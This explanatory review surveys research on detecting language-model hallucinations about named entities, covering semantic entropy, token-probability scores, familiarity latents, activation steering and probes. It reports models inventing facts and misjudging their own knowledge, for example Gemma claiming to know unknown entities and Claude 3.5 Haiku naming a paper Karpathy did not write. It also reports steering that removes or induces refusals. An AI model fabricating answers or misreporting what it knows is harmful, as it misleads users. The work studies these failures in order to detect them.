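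| Sampled birthplaces | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Portland, Leeds, Chicago, Perth, Toronto | −5 × (0.2 ln 0.2) = ln 5 | 1.61 |
| Portland four times, Leeds once | −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) | 0.50 |
| Portland five times | −(1 ln 1) | 0 |

A system could withhold the answer above some threshold, such as 1. It would then return no answer in the first case and return "Portland" in the other two.

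Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five question sets and sampled ten answers per question. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning and 0.70 for P(True).

They also applied the simpler version to GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little else written about them online. Their program split the biographies into 150 claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. Semantic entropy was better at finding the false claims than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

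Grouping answers by meaning can cause false alarms. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

The main drawback is the computation needed to generate and compare the extra answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) offers a statistical estimate that takes less computation, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes probes that predict semantic entropy from activations. The original method is still in use, for example in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors.

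### When the model repeats the same invention

In the last row of the table, the model answers "Portland" every time, so the entropy is zero whether or not Portland is right. Consistency shows that the model strongly favours one answer, but not that it has learned anything about Brenda Johnston. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only errors that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

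In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied self-consistent errors, which they defined as wrong answers whose meaning stayed the same in all 15 further samples. On trivia and science questions, semantic entropy separated other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, which is about chance or worse.

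That result is almost inevitable, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their consistency. The weaker performance of P(True) is more informative. Its AUROC was 0.53 to 0.75 on these errors, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 on others, which suggests that asking a model to check a wrong answer it keeps repeating doesn't help much either.

Self-consistent errors may also matter more as models improve. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Comparing a model's own answers would therefore catch a smaller share of mistakes in larger models.

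Comparing answers with a second model should expose many of the invented answers that one model repeats. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen 2.5 14B consistently gave a wrong answer. Two models could still make the same guess from a name, though. For example, both might well call "Roman Lewandowicz" a Polish footballer.

### Scoring each name in a text

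Semantic entropy gives one score per question, but a sentence can be partly right. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", for example, the date is correct but the place is wrong. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether token probabilities can identify the wrong part. Its dataset, HalluEntity, divides 157 ChatGPT biographies into 18,785 short units and labels each as hallucinated or not. The paper calls these units entities, but they include phrases like "strategic thinking" as well as names.

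The basic score is the negative logarithm of each token's probability, averaged over the tokens in the unit. If a place name has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, their scores are 0.69 and 2.30, and the name scores 1.50. A higher score means the name was less expected. Computing the score requires only one pass through the text and no extra answers.

The basic score did poorly, with an AUROC of 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3 8B. At the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms, only 18% of the units it flagged were hallucinated, barely above the 15% in the whole dataset. A correct name can have a low probability simply because many other names or phrases could have come next.

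The best of the five methods, called Focus, had an AUROC of 0.78. It scores only keywords, adjusts for how common each word is, and passes uncertainty on from earlier words to later ones that depend on them. At its best threshold it caught 66% of the hallucinated units, but 62% of the units it flagged were factually accurate. In a biography of the actress Taral Hicks, for instance, it wrongly flagged "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale". Using a larger model to supply the probabilities usually made little difference.

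The test may underrate token probabilities, because ChatGPT wrote the biographies while 17 other models supplied the probabilities. Manakul and colleagues had scored GPT-3's sentences by their average token probability. This method reached 83 on their measure with GPT-3's own probabilities but only 75 with LLaMA's, barely above the 73 for random flagging.

Yeh and colleagues also found that errors became more common as a sentence went on, from 9% in the first six words to 36% in the last six. The basic score fell as the models became more confident, so it missed more errors towards the end of a sentence.

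## How a model recognises a name and decides whether to answer

Researchers can also examine a model's activations while it reads a name, and change them to see whether this affects the answer. In several models, they have found activations that differ between familiar and unfamiliar names. By changing these activations, they can make a model decline to discuss a famous athlete or make up facts about a nonexistent one. It is less clear whether models normally use these activations to decide whether to answer.

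### From the name to the facts

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model used in much of this research, has 26. It keeps a list of 2,304 numbers for each token, and each layer adds to those numbers. Layers contain *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the list for the final token determines which token the model is likely to write next.

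On its own, the token "James" in "LeBron James" could refer to many people. Ferrando and colleagues found that attention heads in Gemma's early layers combine the parts of a name at its last token. Heads in later layers then extract facts about the entity, such as a player's team, and move them to the end of the prompt, where the model uses them to generate its answer.

They located these steps with *activation patching*:

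1. Run the model on a prompt about a known player and save its activations.
2. Run it on the same prompt about an unknown player.
3. During the second run, replace the activations at one place with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the output moves towards the known player's answer.

Suppose the model answers "Lakers" for the known player and "Warriors" for the unknown one. The measure is

recovered share = (Lakers − Warriors, after patching) / (Lakers − Warriors, known player)

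where each team name stands for the score the model gives that word before converting scores to probabilities. If the difference is 4 for the known player and 3 after patching, the recovered share is 0.75, so the replaced activations carry much of the information that leads to "Lakers".

### Sparse autoencoders

Patching shows where information about a player is, but not what the numbers there mean. Any one of the 2,304 numbers may contribute to representing many different things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate program that rewrites the whole list as a combination of a few patterns, which often have a meaning people can recognise:

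x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Here x is the model's list of numbers and b is a constant list. Each pattern, or *latent*, has a fixed *direction* d, which is also a list of 2,304 numbers, and an activation a, which measures how strongly the pattern is present. Most of the activations are zero. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this quantity small:

loss = (reconstruction error)² + λ × (number of active latents)

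The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards using few latents, and λ sets the balance between them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) applies an autoencoder to a Qwen model, describing each list with 50 of the 32,768 available latents. Researchers don't specify in advance what the latents should represent, but work it out afterwards from the text that activates each one.

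### Finding latents for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues searched a public set of autoencoders for latents that respond to familiarity. They used their set of known and unknown entities, drawn from 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs. They then recorded which latents were active at the last token of each name. A latent's separation score for unknown entities is

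s(unknown) = f(unknown) − f(known)

where f(unknown) is the share of unknown names that activate it and f(known) is the share of known names that do. A latent active on 60% of unknown names and 5% of known ones scores 0.55. The score for known entities is the same subtraction in reverse.

A latent might respond only to unfamiliar basketball players. To find more general latents, Ferrando and colleagues scored each one separately on the four entity types and took its lowest score. They then chose the latent whose lowest score was highest, excluding any active on more than 2% of random tokens.

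The chosen known-entity latent was active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity latent was active on the altered titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan". Separation scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and levelled off. The latents that worked best across all four entity types were also in the middle layers. Llama 3.1 8B and a larger Gemma 2 model showed a similar pattern.

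Neither latent separates the two groups perfectly. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) repeated the test on 800 entities not used to choose the latents and got an AUROC of 0.874 for the known-entity latent and 0.745 for the unknown-entity one.

### Steering Gemma 2

*Steering* means changing activations along a chosen direction to see how behaviour changes. With an autoencoder latent, it amounts to adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the model's list:

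new x = x + αd

α sets the steering strength. Ferrando and colleagues found the latents in the base version of Gemma 2, which only continues text. They then steered the chat version, which Google trained to decline some questions it could not answer. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities and steered at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that follow the question.

Strengthening the unknown-entity latent made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question, while strengthening the known-entity latent slightly reduced refusals. Altering the model's weights so that no part of it could write along the unknown-entity direction reduced refusals sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

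Steering could also produce hallucinations. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player, but made up an answer when Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the known-entity latent.

The effect of steering depends on its strength, α. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, Gemma answered "Berlin, Germany" without steering. At α = 200 it answered that it had no access to such information, and at 400 that it couldn't find a player of that name. At 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 800 it changed his name to "Leo Barnhart". Ferrando and colleagues used strengths of 400 to 550 in the main test, which made the added vector about twice as long as the model's own activation vector.

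Steering also affected the attention heads that extract facts. These heads normally attend less to the last token of a name when the name is unknown. Strengthening the unknown-entity latent reduced their attention even for known names, while strengthening the known-entity latent increased it. An unfamiliar name may therefore make the model more likely to refuse and also make it retrieve less about the entity.

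Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity. Gemma favoured "yes" even for unknown entities, and steering shifted its answers only slightly. A model can therefore have an internal familiarity signal and still report inaccurately on what it knows.

### A separate signal for uncertain answers

A model can know an entity and still get a question about it wrong. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for latents whose average activation differed between right and wrong answers, leaving out refusals. They read the activations just before the answer began, when the model had processed the whole question.

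In the chat version of the older Gemma 2B, the best latent predicted with an AUROC of 0.732 whether an answer would be right. In ordinary text, it was active on sentences about missing or undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire remained under investigation. The test covered films, cities and songs but not players, because this model declined almost all questions about them.

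This latent responds to the whole question, whereas the known- and unknown-entity latents respond to the name. It could therefore help when a model recognises a bridge but has not learned its opening year. However, its AUROC of 0.732 is too low for it to be relied on alone.

### Refusal as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, decides whether to answer. Researchers traced which internal features, similar to the latents above, contributed to the first word of a reply.

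When asked "Which sport does Michael Batkin play?", Haiku apologised and said it had no record of a sports figure with that name. It answered "Basketball" to the same question about Michael Jordan.

In the Batkin case, features related to sport make the model more likely to name a sport, while "can't answer" features make it more likely to apologise. The "can't answer" features are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further. For Batkin, their effect is stronger than that of the sport features, so the model apologises.

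Jordan's name activates features for known entities and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model respond. On this account, Haiku declines unless something about the name or topic stops it, so it does not need to detect that Batkin is unknown.

Anthropic tested this by changing the features. Switching on the "known answer" features made Haiku consistently answer that Batkin played chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

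The default seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When Haiku continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a conversation format, it wrote "Pickleball".

This explanation is incomplete. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question. The changes that did affect its answers were large compared with the features' normal activity. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it finds may be artifacts of the tools.

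### When a familiar name leads to a false answer

If familiarity suppresses refusal, a model may answer because it recognises a name, even when it lacks the requested fact. Haiku did this when asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write.

When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, Haiku replied that it could not confidently name a paper. None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan question were active for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline the Karpathy question too.

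This suggests one way that familiarity without recall can lead to a hallucination. Karpathy's name made the model less likely to refuse, and the model then chose a plausible paper based on its association of him with deep learning. The evidence is a detailed study of one example, so it does not show how many hallucinations arise this way.

A detector that measures only familiarity would probably make the same mistake, since Karpathy's name is familiar. It could flag Batson's name as unfamiliar but would miss the false answer about Karpathy. Catching that answer requires checking the particular fact.

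### Models that answer by default

Not all models decline by default. Kazei put 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema to Qwen3-1.7B. It gave 402 wrong answers and declined only 147 times, always on questions about events after its training cutoff. It never declined questions about older but obscure facts, such as who won the 1968 Academy Award for Best Actor.

Kazei found autoencoder latents associated with refusal, such as one for the word "As", which opens replies like "As of my knowledge cutoff", but found no latent in the same search that marked made-up answers in general. Kazei concludes that Qwen answers by default, unlike Haiku, which refuses by default. Other autoencoders or methods might still reveal a signal for made-up answers.

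Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly, compared with about a third for Qwen. Kazei suggests that the default depends on the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. The comparison supports this but does not prove it, because the models differ in other ways too.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, provides further evidence that a model's refusals do not always depend on whether it recognises a name. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models tested never declined in 1,600 answers each about real and invented Polish entities, although probes could distinguish the real entities from the invented ones using the models' activations. Gemma-4-12B declined in 52–64% of its answers about real people in each of three professions, compared with 3% of its answers about cities.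 This looks more like caution about people than a general test of what the model knows.

### Steering Gemma-4-12B

Brzezinka tested whether changing familiarity would change refusal in Gemma-4-12B, using the same 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes as the earlier Bielik study.

To calculate the familiarity direction, Brzezinka took the layer 30 activations at the end of each question and subtracted the average for the obscure and invented athletes together from the average for the famous ones. While the model read the question and wrote its answer, he added a multiple of this direction to that layer's activations at every token. Positive multiples made the activations more like those for famous names, and negative multiples made them less like those.

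| Athletes | Refusal rate without steering | Towards familiar (+8) | Towards unfamiliar (−24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Obscure | 81% | 0% | Not reported |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | Not reported |

Refusals for the obscure and invented athletes combined fell from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people it had no knowledge of. Refusal rates changed steadily with the dose. At the two extremes of dose, sampling five answers per athlete gave nearly the same results.

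These doses were smaller than those Ferrando and colleagues used on Gemma 2. A dose of 24 adds a vector about 39% as long as the model's own activation vector, compared with about 200% in their experiment. However, Brzezinka applied the change at every token of the question and answer, so the total effect could still be large.

He also tried three random directions at the same strengths. None produced a refusal, but all damaged the text, and every output was garbled at the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect. Automatic checks found no such damage with the familiarity direction. This shows that the effect did not come merely from making a large change, but not that familiarity is the only direction that could produce it, because a model that writes gibberish cannot give a coherent refusal.

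A second direction, calculated from refused and answered questions at layer 44, had a different effect. Moving the model's activations along it, away from refusal, cut refusals about invented athletes from 64% to 31% and about obscure ones from 81% to 40%. Moving them towards refusal had little effect on refusals about either group and none on refusals about famous athletes. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, so the familiarity direction was not simply the refusal direction.

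Brzezinka lists several limits. The experiment covers one model and one kind of entity, with only 42 athletes in each group. He calculated the directions from the same athletes he tested them on, which could exaggerate the effect. A direction built from some of the athletes separated the others about as well, but he did not repeat the steering test on new athletes. Because the unfamiliar group included invented names, the direction may also reflect popularity or the form of the names. Changing activations at every token does not show that the model normally uses this direction when processing the question.

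### What steering can prove

If moving activations along a direction changes whether a model refuses, some later part of the model responds to that direction. Without intervention, though, the activations might never move far enough along it to have this effect. Che and Li tested this possibility on the two Gemma 2 latents from Ferrando and colleagues.

Che and Li first repeated the original steering, which raised abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. This pushed the unknown-entity latent to about 118, compared with a maximum of about 32 without steering. They then used 400 new questions and set the latent to chosen values at the last token of each name. A value of about 15.5, high but within the latent's normal range, raised abstention by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Raising the latent to 118 added 12 points.

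They also exchanged values between 148 pairs of questions, each with one known and one unknown entity. Gemma abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the unknown ones. The test copies a latent's value from the unknown question into the known one and calculates

share transferred = (change in abstention after copying) / (normal difference in abstention)

A share of 1 would mean that copying the value alone reproduced the whole difference. The share was 0.12 (about 3 percentage points) for the unknown-entity latent and 0.05 for the known-entity latent. Copying values the other way removed 0.07 and 0.20 of the difference, respectively. None of these four effects was clearly different from zero.

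The method can detect larger effects. In a separate test, moving a general refusal direction to a value typical of refused prompts raised refusals by 29 points. Neither latent alone therefore seems likely to account for much of Gemma's normal decision to abstain.

Another experiment showed that information about the entity is still present at that token. The game *Battlefield Play4Free* is also called "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, Che and Li found that using the common name rather than the rare one raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying all the activations at the last token of the common name into the question with the rare name recovered almost the entire gain, but copying only the known-entity latent's value recovered none of it.

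Broader directions, which combine information from many latents, had different effects in the two models. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value of a known–unknown direction from the unknown question into the known one reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention, but copying it the other way removed only 7%. The direction was nearly enough to cause abstention, but the model could abstain without it, perhaps because other activations carried the same information. Gemma 2 showed the opposite pattern, with the first intervention reproducing 27% of the difference and the second removing 61%.

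A direction can also separate real from invented entities without controlling refusal. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, compared such directions in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. One direction for detecting invented entities was about 83 degrees, nearly a right angle, from a direction that produced refusals. Steering along another detection direction, calculated from the model's activations, made the model fabricate more. Strengthening an autoencoder latent for unknown names by a factor of up to 50 left refusals unchanged. Ferrando and colleagues used a different latent, so the two results are compatible.

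Even successful steering may change a model's behaviour less than it seems to. When Kazei steered Qwen towards refusal on questions it had answered wrongly, up to 100% of its replies began with words typical of a refusal, but only 30% declined and the rest went on to answer. Making the model begin with the same words, without changing its activations, had about the same effect. Steering it away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers, so it did not uncover hidden knowledge.

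The familiarity signal is also limited evidence of self-knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that models may represent their own ability to recall facts about an entity, but they caution that this self-knowledge may be specific to factual recall. A model could recognise LeBron James without accurately representing its own reasoning, or even which facts about him it can recall.

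## Reading recognition from activations before the answer

A detector only has to read a model's activations, not change them as steering does. A probe can turn the difference in activations between familiar and unfamiliar names into a score, and software can use that score to decide whether to search or abstain before the user sees a made-up biography.

### How to build a familiarity probe

The usual recipe has six steps:

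1. **Label some entities.** Collect names that the model should know and names that it should not, such as famous and invented athletes.
2. **Run one forward pass per name.** Put each name into the same question and have the model process it without writing an answer.
3. **Save the activations at one token.** This is usually the last token of the name or of the question.
4. **Fit a logistic regression.** This simple classifier learns one weight for each number in the saved list.
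5. **Calibrate the score.** Adjust it so that about 80% of the names that score 0.8 really are familiar.
6. **Set a threshold.** Below it, the system searches or abstains.

The classifier in step 4 calculates

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

Each h is a saved activation, each w is its weight, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1 and 0.5, and b were −0.5. The sum would be 1, and p would be 0.73. In the largest Bielik model, a probe uses 4,096 activations at each layer.

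With that many weights and only a few dozen names, a logistic regression can fit its training examples perfectly without learning anything general, so researchers test it on names they left out of training. Picking the best of 50 layers also makes the result look better than it is. Brzezinka measured this by shuffling the labels of 84 names 1,000 times and repeating the whole procedure each time, including the choice of layer. In 5% of the shuffles, the best layer reached an AUROC of at least 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the model. A probe in a study of this size therefore has to beat about 0.74, rather than the usual chance level of 0.5.

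Brzezinka got slightly higher scores from the token at the end of the name than from the one at the end of the question. But activations at the end of the name reflect its spelling most directly, so he used the end of the question, the more cautious choice, for his main results. By then the model has also read the whole question, so a probe can take account of which fact the user wants.

A common method for step 5 is Platt scaling, which fits a second logistic regression with the probe's raw score as its only input. This normally keeps the names in the same order, so it doesn't affect AUROC. A well-calibrated score can still be useless. In one of Brzezinka's tests, Qwen3-14B answered wrongly for 98% of the real entities. A detector that gave every entity a 98% chance of error would be well calibrated on that test but couldn't pick out the few good answers.

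*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes probes that read activations before the answer from those that read them near its end. Reading before the answer adds almost no computation, because the model processes the question anyway. The main drawback is upkeep. Each probe in *Grounding Probes* (2026) works with only one model, layer and numerical precision. Switching to another model means extracting new activations, which takes under an hour on an A100 data-centre chip.

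### Predicting accuracy from the name alone

In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) showed that a probe can predict how accurately a model will answer questions about an entity. They put 3,472 entities into the phrase "This document describes X" and read the activations at the end of the name, averaged over three layers about three-quarters of the way through the model. They labeled each entity with the share of questions about it that the model answered correctly. For example, Pythia 12B answered 8 of 12 questions about George Washington correctly.

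Across six models, the probe's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for Wikipedia page views. Probes trained on these questions also predicted how much of a biography would be true, with a correlation of about 0.6 in the two models tested. All the models date from 2023 or earlier.

The score also tracks changes in what a model has learned, which page views cannot measure. Gottesman and Geva trained LLaMA 2 7B further on Wikipedia passages about one entity at a time. Across 20 entities, accuracy rose by an average of 0.16 and the probe's prediction by 0.18.

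The same training made the model worse at questions about other entities, but the probe's scores for those entities barely changed. For 85 of them, average accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24. Gottesman and Geva recovered almost all of the lost accuracy by copying the activations for the name past most of the later layers. The facts were still present in the activations, but the later layers no longer turned them into answers. A familiarity score can therefore overestimate how accurately the model will answer.

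A bigger limit is that this probe gives one score per entity. It might estimate that a model will be 55% truthful about Napoleon, but that score doesn't show whether the model can name the military academy he attended.

A probe trained on individual facts comes closer to answering that question. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) asked models in Arabic and English about facts from Arabic Wikipedia, sampling eight answers to each question. A fact counted as known if at least six answers were right, and the probe's unknown examples were facts for which all eight were wrong. The probe read activations at the end of the question and separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.95 on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.92 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.89 on Gemma-4-31B.

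These figures would probably be lower in ordinary use, because Aijaz and colleagues left out facts that a model gets right only some of the time. Labels for those facts are also less stable. When the team drew eight new answers to the same questions, only 60% of these labels stayed the same, compared with 99% of "unknown" labels.

### Famous, obscure and invented Polish names

Brzezinka's study of four Bielik models covered famous, obscure and invented names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. The probes distinguished famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 in every category, even in the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

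He also tried a simpler measure that needs no trained classifier. It captures how evenly activity is spread over the neurons in a layer:

concentration = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Here each p is one neuron's share of the layer's total squared activity. If four neurons are equally active, the result is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and if one neuron has all the activity, it is 1. This measure or a similar one based on entropy separated famous from invented names with scores of 0.95 to 1.00. The method is not entirely free of labels, because Brzezinka used them to choose the best layer and the better of the two measures.

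The familiarity signal was nearly perfect, but the models still made many mistakes about famous athletes. Under strict grading, the four models, from smallest to largest, got 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 athletes fully right. Small models often identified an athlete correctly but then invented achievements, such as a world championship title that Lewandowski never won.

The signal hardly affected refusals either. Only two of the 2,520 replies were refusals, both from the largest model. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged the models from declining, but Gemma-4-12B often declined under the same instruction.

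Probes also separated famous athletes from obscure real ones almost perfectly. They separated obscure athletes from invented ones less well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91. A low familiarity score is therefore a good reason to search for a name, but weak evidence that the person doesn't exist.

Famous names are easy to separate from invented ones. In a second study, Brzezinka built a harder set of 1,440 Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians. It contains 1,200 real entities, spread evenly over ten bands of Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. He tested 12 models from four families: Bielik, PLLuM (another Polish family), Gemma-4 and Qwen3.

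Probes in all four families separated real from invented names, but probe scores rose clearly with popularity only in the Polish models. The correlation between score and page views was 0.57 for Bielik 11B, compared with 0.09 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.11 for Qwen3-14B.

Training on Polish text seems to be the reason. Two PLLuM models are existing Llama and Mistral models trained further on Polish. Their correlations are 0.36 and 0.28, compared with 0.19 and 0.10 for the original models. Model size mattered less, since Qwen3's correlation stayed near zero from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

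Bielik 11B's accuracy also rose with popularity, from 6% in the least-viewed band to 68% in the most-viewed band. Qwen3-14B reached only 16% in the most-viewed band.

### Invented names and wrong answers

On the largest model of each family, Brzezinka compared the probe with semantic entropy, which measures how far repeated answers differ in meaning. He trained the probe to separate real from invented names and tested it on 320 other entities. He used each method to pick out the invented names and to predict which real entities the model would mostly get wrong. The table gives the AUROC for each.

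| Model | Invented names: probe | Invented names: semantic entropy | Wrong answers: probe | Wrong answers: semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.76 |

The probe was clearly better at finding invented names. It also beat Brzezinka's versions of MIND, EigenTrack and D²HScore, three detectors that read activations while the model writes. The best alternative scored 0.14 to 0.30 lower than the probe, depending on the model.

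One reason is that the probe was trained on real and invented names, so the test matched its training. Semantic entropy has no such training, and it misses made-up answers that the model repeats. It is also low when the model declines to answer all five times.

Predicting wrong answers is a different problem, because a model can recognise a footballer and still invent a title for him. Semantic entropy can detect this if the invented title changes from one answer to the next. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over the four models, compared with 0.70 for the probe.

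Most of that gap comes from Gemma. Without it, both methods average 0.80. The comparison is also imprecise, because Qwen3 answered mostly correctly for only 7 of the 240 real entities and PLLuM for 25. The difference between the best and second-best methods was not statistically clear for any model.

The earlier Bielik study had similar results for famous athletes alone. A probe trained to predict errors reached 0.93 on the largest model, but that model answered wrongly about only nine athletes in the test. On the smallest model, whose answers were split almost evenly between right and wrong, the probe reached 0.58, well within the range of chance.

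The probe still has the advantage of working before the model answers, whereas semantic entropy can detect a problem only after the model has written something. Among methods that work before the answer, the probe was the best or nearly the best on all four models at choosing which entities to answer about.

### Spelling, templates and refusals

Invented names can look odd, so a probe might be responding to spelling rather than recognition. Brzezinka matched real and invented names for length in tokens, then trained classifiers on the letters alone. The best one, which used short sequences of characters, reached an AUROC of 0.786. His probes reached 0.86 to 0.93, so spelling could explain much of their performance, but not all of it.

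Galeone and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 2 2B. Using only the magnitude of the name's embedding (the vector that enters the model's first layer), they correctly classified 83% of entities as real or invented. Their probe made no errors from layer 5 onwards, but many of the invented names, such as "Norlandia", are easy to spot as fake.

Tests with only real entities are more convincing. Brzezinka's separation of famous from obscure athletes and the test on Arabic Wikipedia both avoid invented spellings. In the Arabic test, Aijaz and colleagues found that question length alone reached an AUROC of at most 0.58 and popularity alone at most 0.60. When they compared only questions of similar length, the probe's AUROC for Gemma-4-31B fell from 0.89 to 0.83, which is still much higher than length or popularity achieved.

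The wording of the question can also distort a probe's results. In the Bielik study, Brzezinka asked "Who is X?" about people but "What is X?" about cities. Probes trained on one group of people worked almost perfectly on another, but in the 7-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on cities scored only 0.64 on athletes.

He then used the same question, "What do you know about X?", for both writers and cities. Probes trained on writers scored at least 0.999 on cities. Probes trained on cities still scored only about 0.82 on writers in the two largest models, so wording was not the only cause of the low scores. Anyone building a probe for real use would need to train and test it on many phrasings.

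Changing the language of the question reduced the probes' AUROC less. Brzezinka kept the Polish names and switched the rest of the question between Polish and English. On names not seen in training, probes on the Bielik models kept 98–100% of their AUROC, and probes on the two Gemma-4 models kept 74–93%.

The probe's score of 0.41 in the table for predicting Gemma's wrong answers is worse than chance, largely because of how the grader treated refusals. The grader, another language model, marked about 88% of refusals as correct. Gemma mostly declined to answer when a name was unfamiliar, so it often got credit for correct answers on entities with low familiarity scores.

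Counting refusals separately raises Gemma's error rate from 60% of all the real entities to 90% of those it answered about. Gemma was mostly right about only 13 of the 149 entities it answered about, too few to say how well the probe predicts its errors. A fair test would need to score whether the model answered separately from whether its answer was right.

The two Polish studies are also small and have a single author. The first has only 42 names of each kind per group, and Claude models graded all its answers. In the second, GPT-5.2 regraded 960 answers and agreed with Claude on 90% of them. Brzezinka also had to adapt the rival detectors, so their scores may differ from those of the original versions.

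### Invented entities in long answers

A check on the question comes too early to catch an entity that the model invents later in its answer. If someone asks for a summary of a famous court case, every name in the question may be familiar, but the model can still make up a witness, a date or a citation three paragraphs into the answer.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model writes it. To get labels, they had models write long answers about science, history, medicine, law and famous people. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the names, dates, places and citations and searched the web for each one. An entity counted as hallucinated if Claude could not verify it or if it was wrong in context, such as a real date attached to the wrong event.

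The probe uses the same kind of formula as a familiarity probe and is applied near the model's final layer. An entity's score is the highest among its tokens. Part of the training also uses this highest score, so that the probe doesn't have to flag a whole phrase when only part of it is wrong, such as the final "02" in "born in 2002".

Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version that uses a method called LoRA to make small changes to the model itself. These changes can alter what the model writes, so the training penalises moving too far from its original behaviour. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network.

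On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, the LoRA version 0.90, and a version of semantic entropy that samples ten continuations before each entity 0.71. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities, the simple probe caught 65% of hallucinated entities, the LoRA version 72%, and semantic entropy 39%. At those thresholds, an answer with 50 entities, all supported, would get about five false flags.

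Probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long text, while probes trained on long text did nearly as well on trivia as those trained on trivia.

The labels contain many errors. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. When Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 mistakes into text based on Wikipedia, the labelling process caught 81%, but it also marked 16% of the unchanged entities as hallucinated. Labelling errors affect both the probes' training and their scores, so their true accuracy is uncertain.

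The probes also worked on text written by other models, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of the original, so they can't depend much on information that only the writing model has, such as a record of having guessed. They may instead compare the text with what the reading model has learned, or pick up general signs of invention. Either signal would be useful in a detector but wouldn't be good evidence that a model's activations record when it is making something up.

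Obeso and colleagues tested stopping the answer as soon as a token's score exceeded a threshold, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without the check, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds raised this accuracy, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. They concluded that the method was not yet reliable enough for practical use.

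### How many alarms are right

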